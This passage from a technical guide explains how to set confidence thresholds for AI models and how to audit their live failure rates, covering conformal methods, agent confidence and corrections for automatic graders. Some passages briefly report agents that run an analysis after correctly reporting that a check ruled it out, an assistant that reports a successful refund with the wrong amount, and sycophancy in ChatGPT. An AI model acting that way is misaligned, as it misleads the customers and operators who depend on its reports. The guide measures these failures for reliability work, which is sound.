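The company must also finish the score before it chooses the threshold. When Gurram trained a flexible score on the same items used to set the threshold, the mean error rate was 12.7% against a 10% limit, and 95% of splits exceeded the limit. Training the score on one half of the receipts and setting the threshold on the other brought the mean down to 9.2%. Even a new prompt can make a threshold invalid. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with an ordinary prompt and then told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. The error rate rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit, until they set a new threshold. The company needs checks after launch to detect changes like this, because the original certificate doesn't cover them.

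The bound limits the rate of errors that graders would record, which can be lower than the real rate if graders miss errors. If the assistant's graders had caught only half of its failures, the 800 answers would contain 32 errors instead of 16. The Clopper-Pearson bound would then be 6.4%, and the threshold would not qualify. In their TriviaQA test, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was above 0.6. Such a test might well accept "30 days from delivery" when the right answer is "14 days from delivery".

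Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues deal with this by checking their automatic grader by hand. For a dataset with long answers, they set the grader strictly enough that it made 4 mistakes in 100 checked examples, then allowed for the true error rate to be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. That allowance would use up all of a 5% limit, so the grader would have to be much more accurate.

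Graders who fail too many good answers reduce coverage but don't push the error rate above the limit. When Salem and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 9%, and the error rate stayed within the limit in every trial. Gurram's automatic labels also erred on the strict side. Three people rechecked 149 released items and found two wrong (1.3%), far below the 10% limit.

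An overall limit does not limit the error rate for each group of users. The certificate would still be valid if all 16 errors were among the 200 answers about returns, as in the earlier calibration example, which is an error rate of 8% for that group. If answers about returns then grew from a quarter of the released answers to three quarters, the overall error rate would be about 6%.

Salem and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate thresholds for each difficulty level brought both figures to zero. The levels were based on the models' own confidence, which exaggerated the effect for Qwen. When another model's confidence defined them, Qwen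 exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with a single threshold. However, certifying every group at once reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% on the original mix of questions.

Limiting the error rate is even harder for groups missing from the calibration set. Zhou and Wang calibrated on three simulated groups and tested on three others. With Clopper-Pearson thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 30% of trials, when at most 10% of trials were allowed to exceed it. Using the strictest threshold that any calibration group needed reduced this to between 0% and 7%, but with an error limit of 10%, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. A company that expects queries about a new product line or in a new language would do better to label some of them before setting the threshold.

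### When no threshold qualifies

If no candidate passes, either the calibration set is too small or the model and its score are not good enough. The zero-error case gives the minimum number of released answers for a limit α:

- Clopper-Pearson: n ≥ ln(1/γ) / ln(1 / (1 − α))
- Hoeffding: n ≥ ln(1/γ) / (2α²)

With a 5% limit, 95% confidence and 20 candidate thresholds, certifying a threshold requires at least 117 released answers without an error using Clopper-Pearson, or 1,199 using Hoeffding. A company with 100 labels can't certify any threshold under these settings, even if its assistant makes no errors. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B for a 10% limit with a single threshold, 25 labelled questions gave no coverage, 50 gave 28% and 500 gave 70%.

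More labels won't help if the most confident answers are wrong too often. Scores with few distinct values cause a similar problem. In one of Gurram's tests, a processing fault left the score with so few values that the strictest possible threshold released 245 items at once. Of these, 11.4% were wrong, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. Restoring the missing signal separated the tied items and made certification possible again. Stated confidence also produces many ties, which will probably need to be separated too.

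The company can send every query to a person or accept a higher limit until it has more labels or a better score. It should not keep drawing new calibration sets until one passes. Each attempt has up to a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold, so the chance of this happening at least once in 14 attempts could be about 50%. If the company expects to need a second attempt, it can plan for one by limiting the chance to 2.5% for each attempt.

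## Applying thresholds to long answers, code and multi-step tasks

So far, the invented assistant has given short answers with one score each. Suppose the company now lets it write buying guides with twenty claims each and process returns that take twenty steps. If every claim or step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

A single confidence score for the whole response works poorly for long answers, code and multi-step tasks. Suppose a guide makes twenty claims and has a perfectly calibrated score of 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 releases it, although 18% of guides with that score contain an error. A threshold of 0.95 withholds it, including its nineteen or twenty correct claims. When a model processes a customer's return, a score computed at the end may arrive after the refund has gone out.

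### Why step errors don't simply multiply

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the multiplication into a formula for the longest task that a model can finish with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

number of steps ≈ ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, but a 95% chance of completing one with only 5 steps. At 99.9% per step, the task can have 693 steps for a 50% chance of success, or 51 for a 95% chance. These calculations assume that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake.

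Their own experiment contradicts the first two assumptions. Models had to look up a number at each step and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps fewer than half its runs were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would have been. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier replies, its later steps became less accurate. Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

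Reasoning models can still do worse on the same steps when the task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared accuracy on identical opening steps in four experiments on two open reasoning models. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy in all four, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. A company therefore can't estimate reliability on long tasks by multiplying out the reliability it measured on short ones.

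Errors can also cluster in a few hard tasks, in which case multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates how many tasks succeed. Suppose steps never fail in 95% of tasks and fail one time in five in the other 5%. The average step is still 99% reliable, but 95% of twenty-step tasks succeed, rather than the 82% that multiplication gives.

It is hard to tell from success rates how failures build up within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would need. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, found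 that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Some researchers concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's kind of curve can't establish that the risk falls, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

Repeated runs show how much tasks differ. Zhao reports that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

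### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

For a long answer, the system can apply the threshold to each claim. Suppose the assistant's reply about returning a laptop contains five:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| You have 14 days from delivery | 0.97 | Yes |
| The refund takes up to ten days | 0.90 | Yes |
| You can return an opened laptop | 0.85 | Yes |
| The security seal must be intact | 0.71 | Yes |
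| We pay the postage | 0.62 | No |

A threshold of 0.8 removes the false promise about postage and keeps the deadline. It also removes the condition about the seal, so a customer who has broken the seal may now expect a refund.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to set this threshold with a guarantee. For a system that removes claims by score, it works like this:

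1. Split n calibration answers into claims, then score and grade each claim.
2. For each answer, record the highest score of any wrong claim. In the laptop reply this is 0.62. If no claim is wrong, record a value below every possible score.
3. Choose the accepted chance of an error, α, and sort the recorded values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
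4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and merge them into a reply.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest recorded value. If new answers come from the same source, the score of the next answer's highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the recorded values. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the filter removes every wrong claim. As with conformal risk control, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

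Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The method kept most of the claims and raised the share of answers with no wrong claims from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of short biographies, and from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

But an answer with no claims left also has no wrong claims, so the guarantee counts it as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for a system that searches for evidence before it answers. These are their results for GPT-6 Luna with a target of 95%. The last two columns follow from the first two:

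| Questions | Replies with any text left | Fully supported, among those | Fully supported, counting empty replies | Questions that got a fully supported reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 96% | 98% | 49% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 95% | 98% | 35% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 89% | 98% | 15% |

On Natural Questions, the system appears to beat its target comfortably only because 83% of its replies were empty. The filter cut the share of questions that got a fully supported reply from 65% to 15%. It made the remaining replies more reliable, but they still fell short of 95%. The exact percentages are uncertain because each test had only 60 questions and GPT-6 Luna judged the support for its own claims, but the problem with how empty replies are counted doesn't depend on them. An empty reply is an abstention, so a company should report coverage separately from the error rate among non-empty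 replies.

A reply that keeps some text but loses the answer should also count as an abstention. For example, if only "The refund takes up to ten days" remains, a customer who asked about the return deadline has learned nothing useful.

Losing the condition about the security seal is a different problem, because every remaining claim is true on its own. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that checking claims separately is good enough for biographies but fails for reasoning, where one statement depends on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore keeps a claim only with the steps that support it. This requires a map of which claims depend on which, and a reliable map may not be available in practice. The shop could at least treat a rule and its exceptions as a single claim.

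The final merge can also introduce errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a procedure in which another language model combines the surviving claims into one response. That model could change a claim that has already passed the check, so graders should judge the text that customers receive.

### Running code to see whether samples agree

Claim splitting makes little sense for a program, where one wrong character can break everything. But software can run programs and compare their results. Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, a master's thesis at MIT, uses this to build a confidence score:

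1. Language models write many candidate programs for the same task.
2. A model generates test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. The software runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
4. The largest group's share of the programs is the confidence score. If it reaches the threshold, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it abstains.

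This resembles semantic entropy, but it groups programs by what they do instead of sentences by what they mean. Two programs can look very different and behave identically, and changing "<" to "<=" can make a correct program wrong.

Programs that behave differently can end up in the same group if the tests miss the difference. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, m random tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. A hundred tests would miss a 5% difference about 0.6% of the time and a 1% difference about 37% of the time.

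Ravuri sampled 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both now old, for every task in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. The results below are for 212 tasks, after the removal of seven that had several valid outputs:

| What the system returns | Tasks answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random program | 100% | 65% |
| A program from the largest group, with no threshold | 100% | 49% |
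| The same, with a threshold set for 2% errors | 36.8% | 2% |
| The same, with a threshold set for no errors | 15.6% | 0% |

Choosing from the largest group reduced the error rate from 65% to 49%, and abstaining reduced it further to 2%. The largest group was right on 108 tasks, but the threshold for a 2% error rate withheld about 30 of those answers. With the seven excluded tasks included, the system could answer only 31% of tasks at that error rate.

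These figures are also optimistic because Ravuri chose the thresholds on the same tasks used to measure the errors. All 33 programs released at the strictest threshold were correct. Even if Ravuri had chosen that threshold beforehand, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 8.7%.

Like other agreement scores, this one misses errors that most of the samples share. On HumanEval, an easier set of problems, four wrong programs passed the threshold, all because of misread instructions. One task asked for numbers sorted by the sum of their digits but didn't explain how to treat a minus sign. Adding a clarifying sentence to each task fixed all four programs.

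### An agent's confidence before, during and after a task

An agent that works in steps can estimate its chance of success at any point. A low estimate before the start could send the task to a person, one during the task could trigger a request for help, and one at the end could cause the result to be rejected.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested all three on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the repair would work. Newer models have since replaced these:

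| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUC before starting | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Showing the agents the finished repair did not help them pick out the failures, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair made them more confident. The differences in AUC are too small to be sure that seeing the repair made them worse at this. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to reality, and for Claude it raised the AUC to 0.64. For GPT, it didn't improve the AUC, and Platt scaling corrected the overconfidence better than asking for bugs did.

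Claude's confidence estimates during the task were no more useful. The average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many repairs that went on to succeed.

Results are better when an agent rates its own finished run, at least for research on the web. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models state their confidence at every step of long searches and difficult questions. The final score had an average AUC of 0.85, but no score they tried exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often change their line of enquiry during a search, so their confidence halfway through may refer to one they later abandon. Halfway AUCs were higher, between 0.66 and 0.78, in command-line tasks, where earlier actions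 leave lasting changes.

Flagging search runs below a fixed confidence threshold was more precise at the end of a run than halfway through. Overall, 62% of the runs failed. Halfway through, flagging every run with confidence below 0.8 caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged runs failed, hardly more than the overall rate. At the end, the same threshold caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs failed. Raising the threshold to 0.9 at the end caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

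Li and colleagues also found that restarting after a low-confidence final answer gave higher accuracy than pausing to replan when confidence was low midway, for a similar number of steps. Restarting suits read-only work such as searching. But an agent that has already issued a refund can't reverse it by restarting, so the shop needs a check before each step that is hard to undo.

Training can make a model's confidence early in a task more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small, older model when its stated confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Confidence scores like these could help the shop decide which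 returns to send to a person from the start, but would help less in deciding whether to restart a failing attempt.

### Stopping when the evidence says to stop

Sometimes an agent can decide to stop without a confidence score, because a check has already failed. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 data-analysis tasks, mostly from manufacturing. For example, an agent might have to check a measuring instrument before analysing its readings. The benchmark includes versions of the same decision in which the check passes or fails, so an agent can't do well by always stopping or always continuing.

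Across 13 models, agents made the right choice in 92% of cases where they should have continued, but in 19% of cases where they should not have. They often erred despite having understood the check. In 174 of the errors, the agent reported the check's result correctly and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

Telling the agents that they could stop helped some of them. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correctly stopping rose from 17% to 44%, and it did no worse when it should have continued. Another agent's rate of correctly stopping rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%. As with stated thresholds, an instruction can change how often a model stops without making it stop in the right places. When the next step, such as a refund, needs permission, software outside the model should read the result of the check and block the step itself.

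### Consistency across repeated runs

A customer usually gets one run, but an average success rate doesn't show whether some tasks always fail or every task sometimes fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on two tests, GAIA for general assistance and τ-bench for customer service. They measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and a task that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. A task that always fails also scores 1, so consistency has to be read alongside the success rate.

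Consistency was low even for the newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration had improved noticeably. Newer models were generally better at ranking successes above failures on the customer-service test, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for eight runs. The last column shows what independent runs would produce:

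| Model | One run succeeds | All eight succeed | All eight, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | Under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | Under 0.01% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good on a single run, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks every time, while there was no task that Kimi solved every time. A company that could identify the tasks Gemini always solved could safely give them to it.

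*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using the gap between the last two columns to test whether runs are independent. The gap here is large for Opus 5.5, which solved 44% of tasks every time, 43% sometimes and 13% never. Restarting can help only with the 43%, and only if the final confidence score or some other check can be used to identify a good attempt.

### Counting a task that stops halfway

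Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 100 return requests. It should count each request once, by its final outcome, even if the assistant asked a question or restarted along the way:

| Outcome | Requests | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the return correctly | 64 | Covered, right |
| Correctly refuses a late return | 8 | Covered, right |
| Reports success but refunds the wrong amount | 4 | Covered, failure |
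| Stops partway and leaves the order in a wrong state | 5 | Covered, failure |
| Runs out of steps and tells nobody | 1 | Covered, failure |
| Hands over before changing anything | 12 | Abstention |
| Undoes its changes, then hands over | 6 | Abstention |

When an assistant correctly refuses a late return, it has completed the task. A stop counts as an abstention only if a person takes over and the assistant has left nothing wrong behind. If a half-finished return has already affected the customer, stopping does not count as an abstention.

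By these rules, coverage is 82% and the selective error rate is 10 / 82 = 12%. If the shop counted every unfinished request as an abstention, coverage would be 76% and the error rate 4 / 76 = 5%, although customers' experience would be the same. To find out how many of the 18 abstentions were unnecessary, the shop can rerun those requests in a test copy of its systems with handovers switched off, then grade the results.

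## Counting failures in live traffic

Auditing a few hundred randomly chosen answers gives a usable estimate of the live assistant's failure rate. An automatic grader can make the estimate more precise, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect from the grader's high agreement with people.

### Drawing the sample

1. Log every query with its score and the model's answer, including answers that the system withholds. Running the model again later may produce a different answer.
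2. Divide the queries into groups by score, called strata, and draw answers at random from each.
3. Mix the answers together and hide the scores from the graders, who might look less hard for mistakes in an answer marked 0.98. Hide whether the customer saw the answer, too.
4. Calculate the failure rate in each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share of traffic and add up the results.

Suppose the invented assistant receives 100,000 queries in a month and performs as it did in the test. The company grades 500 answers:

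| Stratum | Queries | Answers graded | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given, high score | 60,000 | 300 | 1 | 0.33% |
| Given, score just above the threshold | 20,000 | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| Withheld | 20,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

High-scoring answers make up 75% of the given answers, so the selective error rate is 0.75 × 0.33% + 0.25 × 7% = 2%. Without a threshold, the model would have failed on 0.6 × 0.33% + 0.2 × 7% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6% of all queries. In the withheld sample, about 60% of the abstentions were needless, although with 100 answers the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

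The weights matter whenever the sample doesn't match the traffic. If the company had graded 200 given answers from each stratum and found 1 and 14 failures, pooling the samples would give a failure rate of 15 / 400 = 3.75%. The weighted rate is 0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 7% = 2.1%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this method doesn't need calibrated scores. The scores are used only to sort the answers into groups, and the accuracy estimate comes from random sampling within each group. They simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with 200 labels per audit. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. With equal numbers from each group it was 4.6 points, worse than the roughly 2.8 points expected from a simple random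 sample. Most of GPT-5.5's answers had high confidence, so equal numbers used too many labels on small groups.

For the assistant, a disproportionate sample could be more precise, because most failures come from the smaller stratum. A sample of 160 high-scoring answers and 240 from just above the threshold is as precise as about 680 answers drawn at random. But more than half of such samples would contain no high-scoring failures. The true rate in that stratum could then be as high as 1.9%, which would add 1.4 points to the overall rate. Proportional sampling is the safer default because the threshold can't catch high-scoring failures.

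In 2025, OpenAI measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in a random sample of ChatGPT responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A fixed set of test conversations had shown a 64% drop, so in this case the test gave a reasonable estimate of the change in live traffic.

### Why complaints and low-score reviews mislead

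Many companies already have people checking low-confidence answers, but the failure rate among those answers is not a reliable estimate of the model's overall failure rate. The shop would get 40% if it reviewed only withheld answers and 7% if it reviewed only the given answers just above the threshold. Neither review would cover the 60,000 high-scoring answers. Even if the shop checked all 20,000 answers just above the threshold and found 1,400 failures, the selective error rate could in principle be anything from 1,400 / 80,000 = 1.75% to 61,400 / 80,000 = 77%.

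Counting complaints, by contrast, usually underestimates the failure rate. The assistant's 80,000 answers contain about 1,600 failures, or 2%. If customers report one failure in ten, the shop receives about 160 valid complaints and calculates a rate of 0.2%. If it then adds a feedback button and customers report twice as many failures, the calculated rate doubles even though the assistant hasn't changed.

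Customers also can't report what they don't notice. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, studied a small language model that Apple builds into its devices. They tried to predict which of 3,019 short, high-confidence answers were wrong (2,161 were) from 15 features that a user can see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. The features predicted errors barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. A customer who reads "30 days from delivery" has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return. Complaints are still a good way to discover new kinds of failure, which the company can then look for in its random sample.

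### How many answers to grade

The 400 given answers in the sample contained 8 failures, a rate of 2%. The 95% interval is about 0.9% to 3.9%, using the Clopper-Pearson method with an error allowance of 2.5% at each end. These are the intervals for larger and smaller samples with the same observed rate:

| Answers graded | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.9% to 3.9% |
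| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 1.6% to 2.5% |

A sample without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If 1% of answers were failures, 300 random answers would still contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 = 0.049. When a sample has no failures, a quick rule for the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of answers graded.

Comparing two months takes far more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each month needs about:

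n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a change from 2% to 3%, this is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 labels per month. At four minutes per answer, labeling would take roughly 250 hours. With 400 labels a month, the company would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the same change. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 labels per month.

This kind of sampling is impractical for very rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes ten million samples. It proposes drawing more samples where failures are likely and giving each one less weight, the same principle as weighting strata. The risk is that the extra samples are drawn from the wrong places. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026)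 tests a related approach that first makes failures more common. Its estimates tracked directly counted rates down to a few in 100,000, with so few labels that a direct sample of the same size would usually have contained no failures. But where the amplified sample missed many of the real kinds of failure, the estimates were sometimes far too low or far too high.

### Correcting an automatic grader's count

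A language model can grade every answer for much less than people can, but it also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. Many papers on this subject reverse the terms, using sensitivity for right answers, so copying a formula without checking its definitions can swap the two rates.

Suppose the company's grader has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and it grades 10,000 given answers, of which 2% are failures:

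| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good answers | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 4.54% of the answers, more than twice the real failure rate. It misses 40 failures but raises 294 false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes across 9,800 good answers.

If the company knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged share f to the failure rate r:

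r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 2%. It is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 96%, the same 454 flags would give a failure rate of 0.7%, and if it were 98%, 3.3%. Sensitivity matters much less when failures are rare. Changing it to 70% or 90% gives a rate of 2.3% or 1.8%. The correction can also produce a negative rate. If the grader had flagged only 2.5% of the answers, the formula would give −0.6%, because a grader with 97% specificity is expected to flag 3% of correct answers.

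Medical surveys have the same problem. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) uses a Spanish survey of about 61,000 people and assumes that 5% tested positive for Covid antibodies. The test's measured specificity was 100%, but its 95% interval went down to 96.5%. With the survey's sensitivity of 82.1%, a specificity of 100% implies that 6.1% of people had antibodies, while 96.5% implies 1.9%. Surveying more people wouldn't narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity.

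### Adding the grader's uncertainty to the interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. It starts from the variance of the corrected rate, written here for failures:

Variance ≈ [ f(1 − f) / n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₁ + r² × Se(1 − Se) / m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

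Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of answers that only the grader judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good answers and failures that people labelled. The three terms in the large bracket account for random variation in the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity. The final interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

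Suppose people label another 1,000 random answers and find 20 failures. The grader flags 16 of these failures and 29 of the 980 good answers, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are again about 80% and 97%. If those values were exact, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 1.5% to 2.5%. Allowing for uncertainty in them widens the interval to 0.5% to 3.7%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so having the grader judge a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

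In simulations with 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried. An interval based on the uncorrected count almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

They also show how to divide the labels between failures and good answers. The company first labels a small pilot set, for example ten of each, to get rough error rates. It then aims for:

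m₀ / m₁ ≈ f / (1 − f) × √[ (1 − Se) / (1 − Sp) ]

For the assistant's grader, this ratio is 0.12, so 1,000 labels should cover about 109 failures and 891 good answers. That split gives a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.0 for an equal split. At a 2% failure rate, finding 109 failures by random sampling would take about 5,450 labels. But a random sample of 1,000, with 20 failures and 980 good answers, gives about the same margin of error as the recommended split, and the company doesn't have to search for extra failures.

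The company could also use only its 1,000 human labels. Twenty failures in 1,000 give an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better, assuming that automatic grades are unlimited and that sensitivity and specificity are equal. If half the answers are failures, both must be above about 85%. Applied to a failure rate of 2%, their condition requires more than 98%. They also tested several graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and report that none was yet good enough to beat human labels alone, although stronger models came closer.

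### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen uses human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. If those labels come from a random sample of current traffic, they also show the failure rate directly, and it is wasteful to ignore that. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses them to measure how far the grader's count is off on average:

r = f − (false alarms − missed failures) / m

In the sample of m = 1,000 labelled answers, the grader raised 29 false alarms and missed 4 failures. It therefore overcounted failures by 29 − 4 = 25, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4.54% − 2.5% = 2.04%.

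A refined version, PPI++, begins with the failure rate in the human sample and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the two flagged shares:

r = r(labelled) + λ × [ f − f(labelled) ]

At λ = 0 this is the human estimate alone, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The software chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.32 here. Using the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the methods compare as follows for 1,000 human labels and 10,000 automatic grades:

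| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.53 |
| PPI | ±1.19 |
| Human labels only | ±0.87 |
| PPI++ | ±0.75 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, by as much as about 320 more labels would. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen when the labels are a random subset of the answers, and that PPI++ is as precise as any method of this kind can be. In their tests on Chatbot Arena with only 40 to 50 human labels, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

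The ranking changes when the labels are old. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same now as when people labelled the answers. PPI assumes that the average difference between the grader's count and the real rate is the same. Suppose the company reuses last month's labels:

| What has changed | True rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
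| More failures, same grader error rates | 6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Grader's false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 5% | 2% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |

Rogan-Gladen is the only method that stays correct when nothing but the failure rate changes. PPI++ does worst because it relies most on last month's failure rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms Rogan-Gladen's advantage in an experiment where the labelled and test sets had different shares of good answers. Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method, which normally needs fewer labels, had a bias of up to 14 points.

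All three go wrong when the grader's behaviour changes. This can happen when the company switches models, because a grader may recognise one model's mistakes better than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two older open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. When Fiedler applied the same grader error rates to both models, Rogan-Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true lead.

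The company should therefore label a fresh random sample each month and combine it with the grader's results using PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is useful between audits if there is good reason to think the grader's error rates haven't changed. With very few labels, a third option is to limit the error rates to values that the labels make plausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% this way, and up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence.

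### How good the graders are

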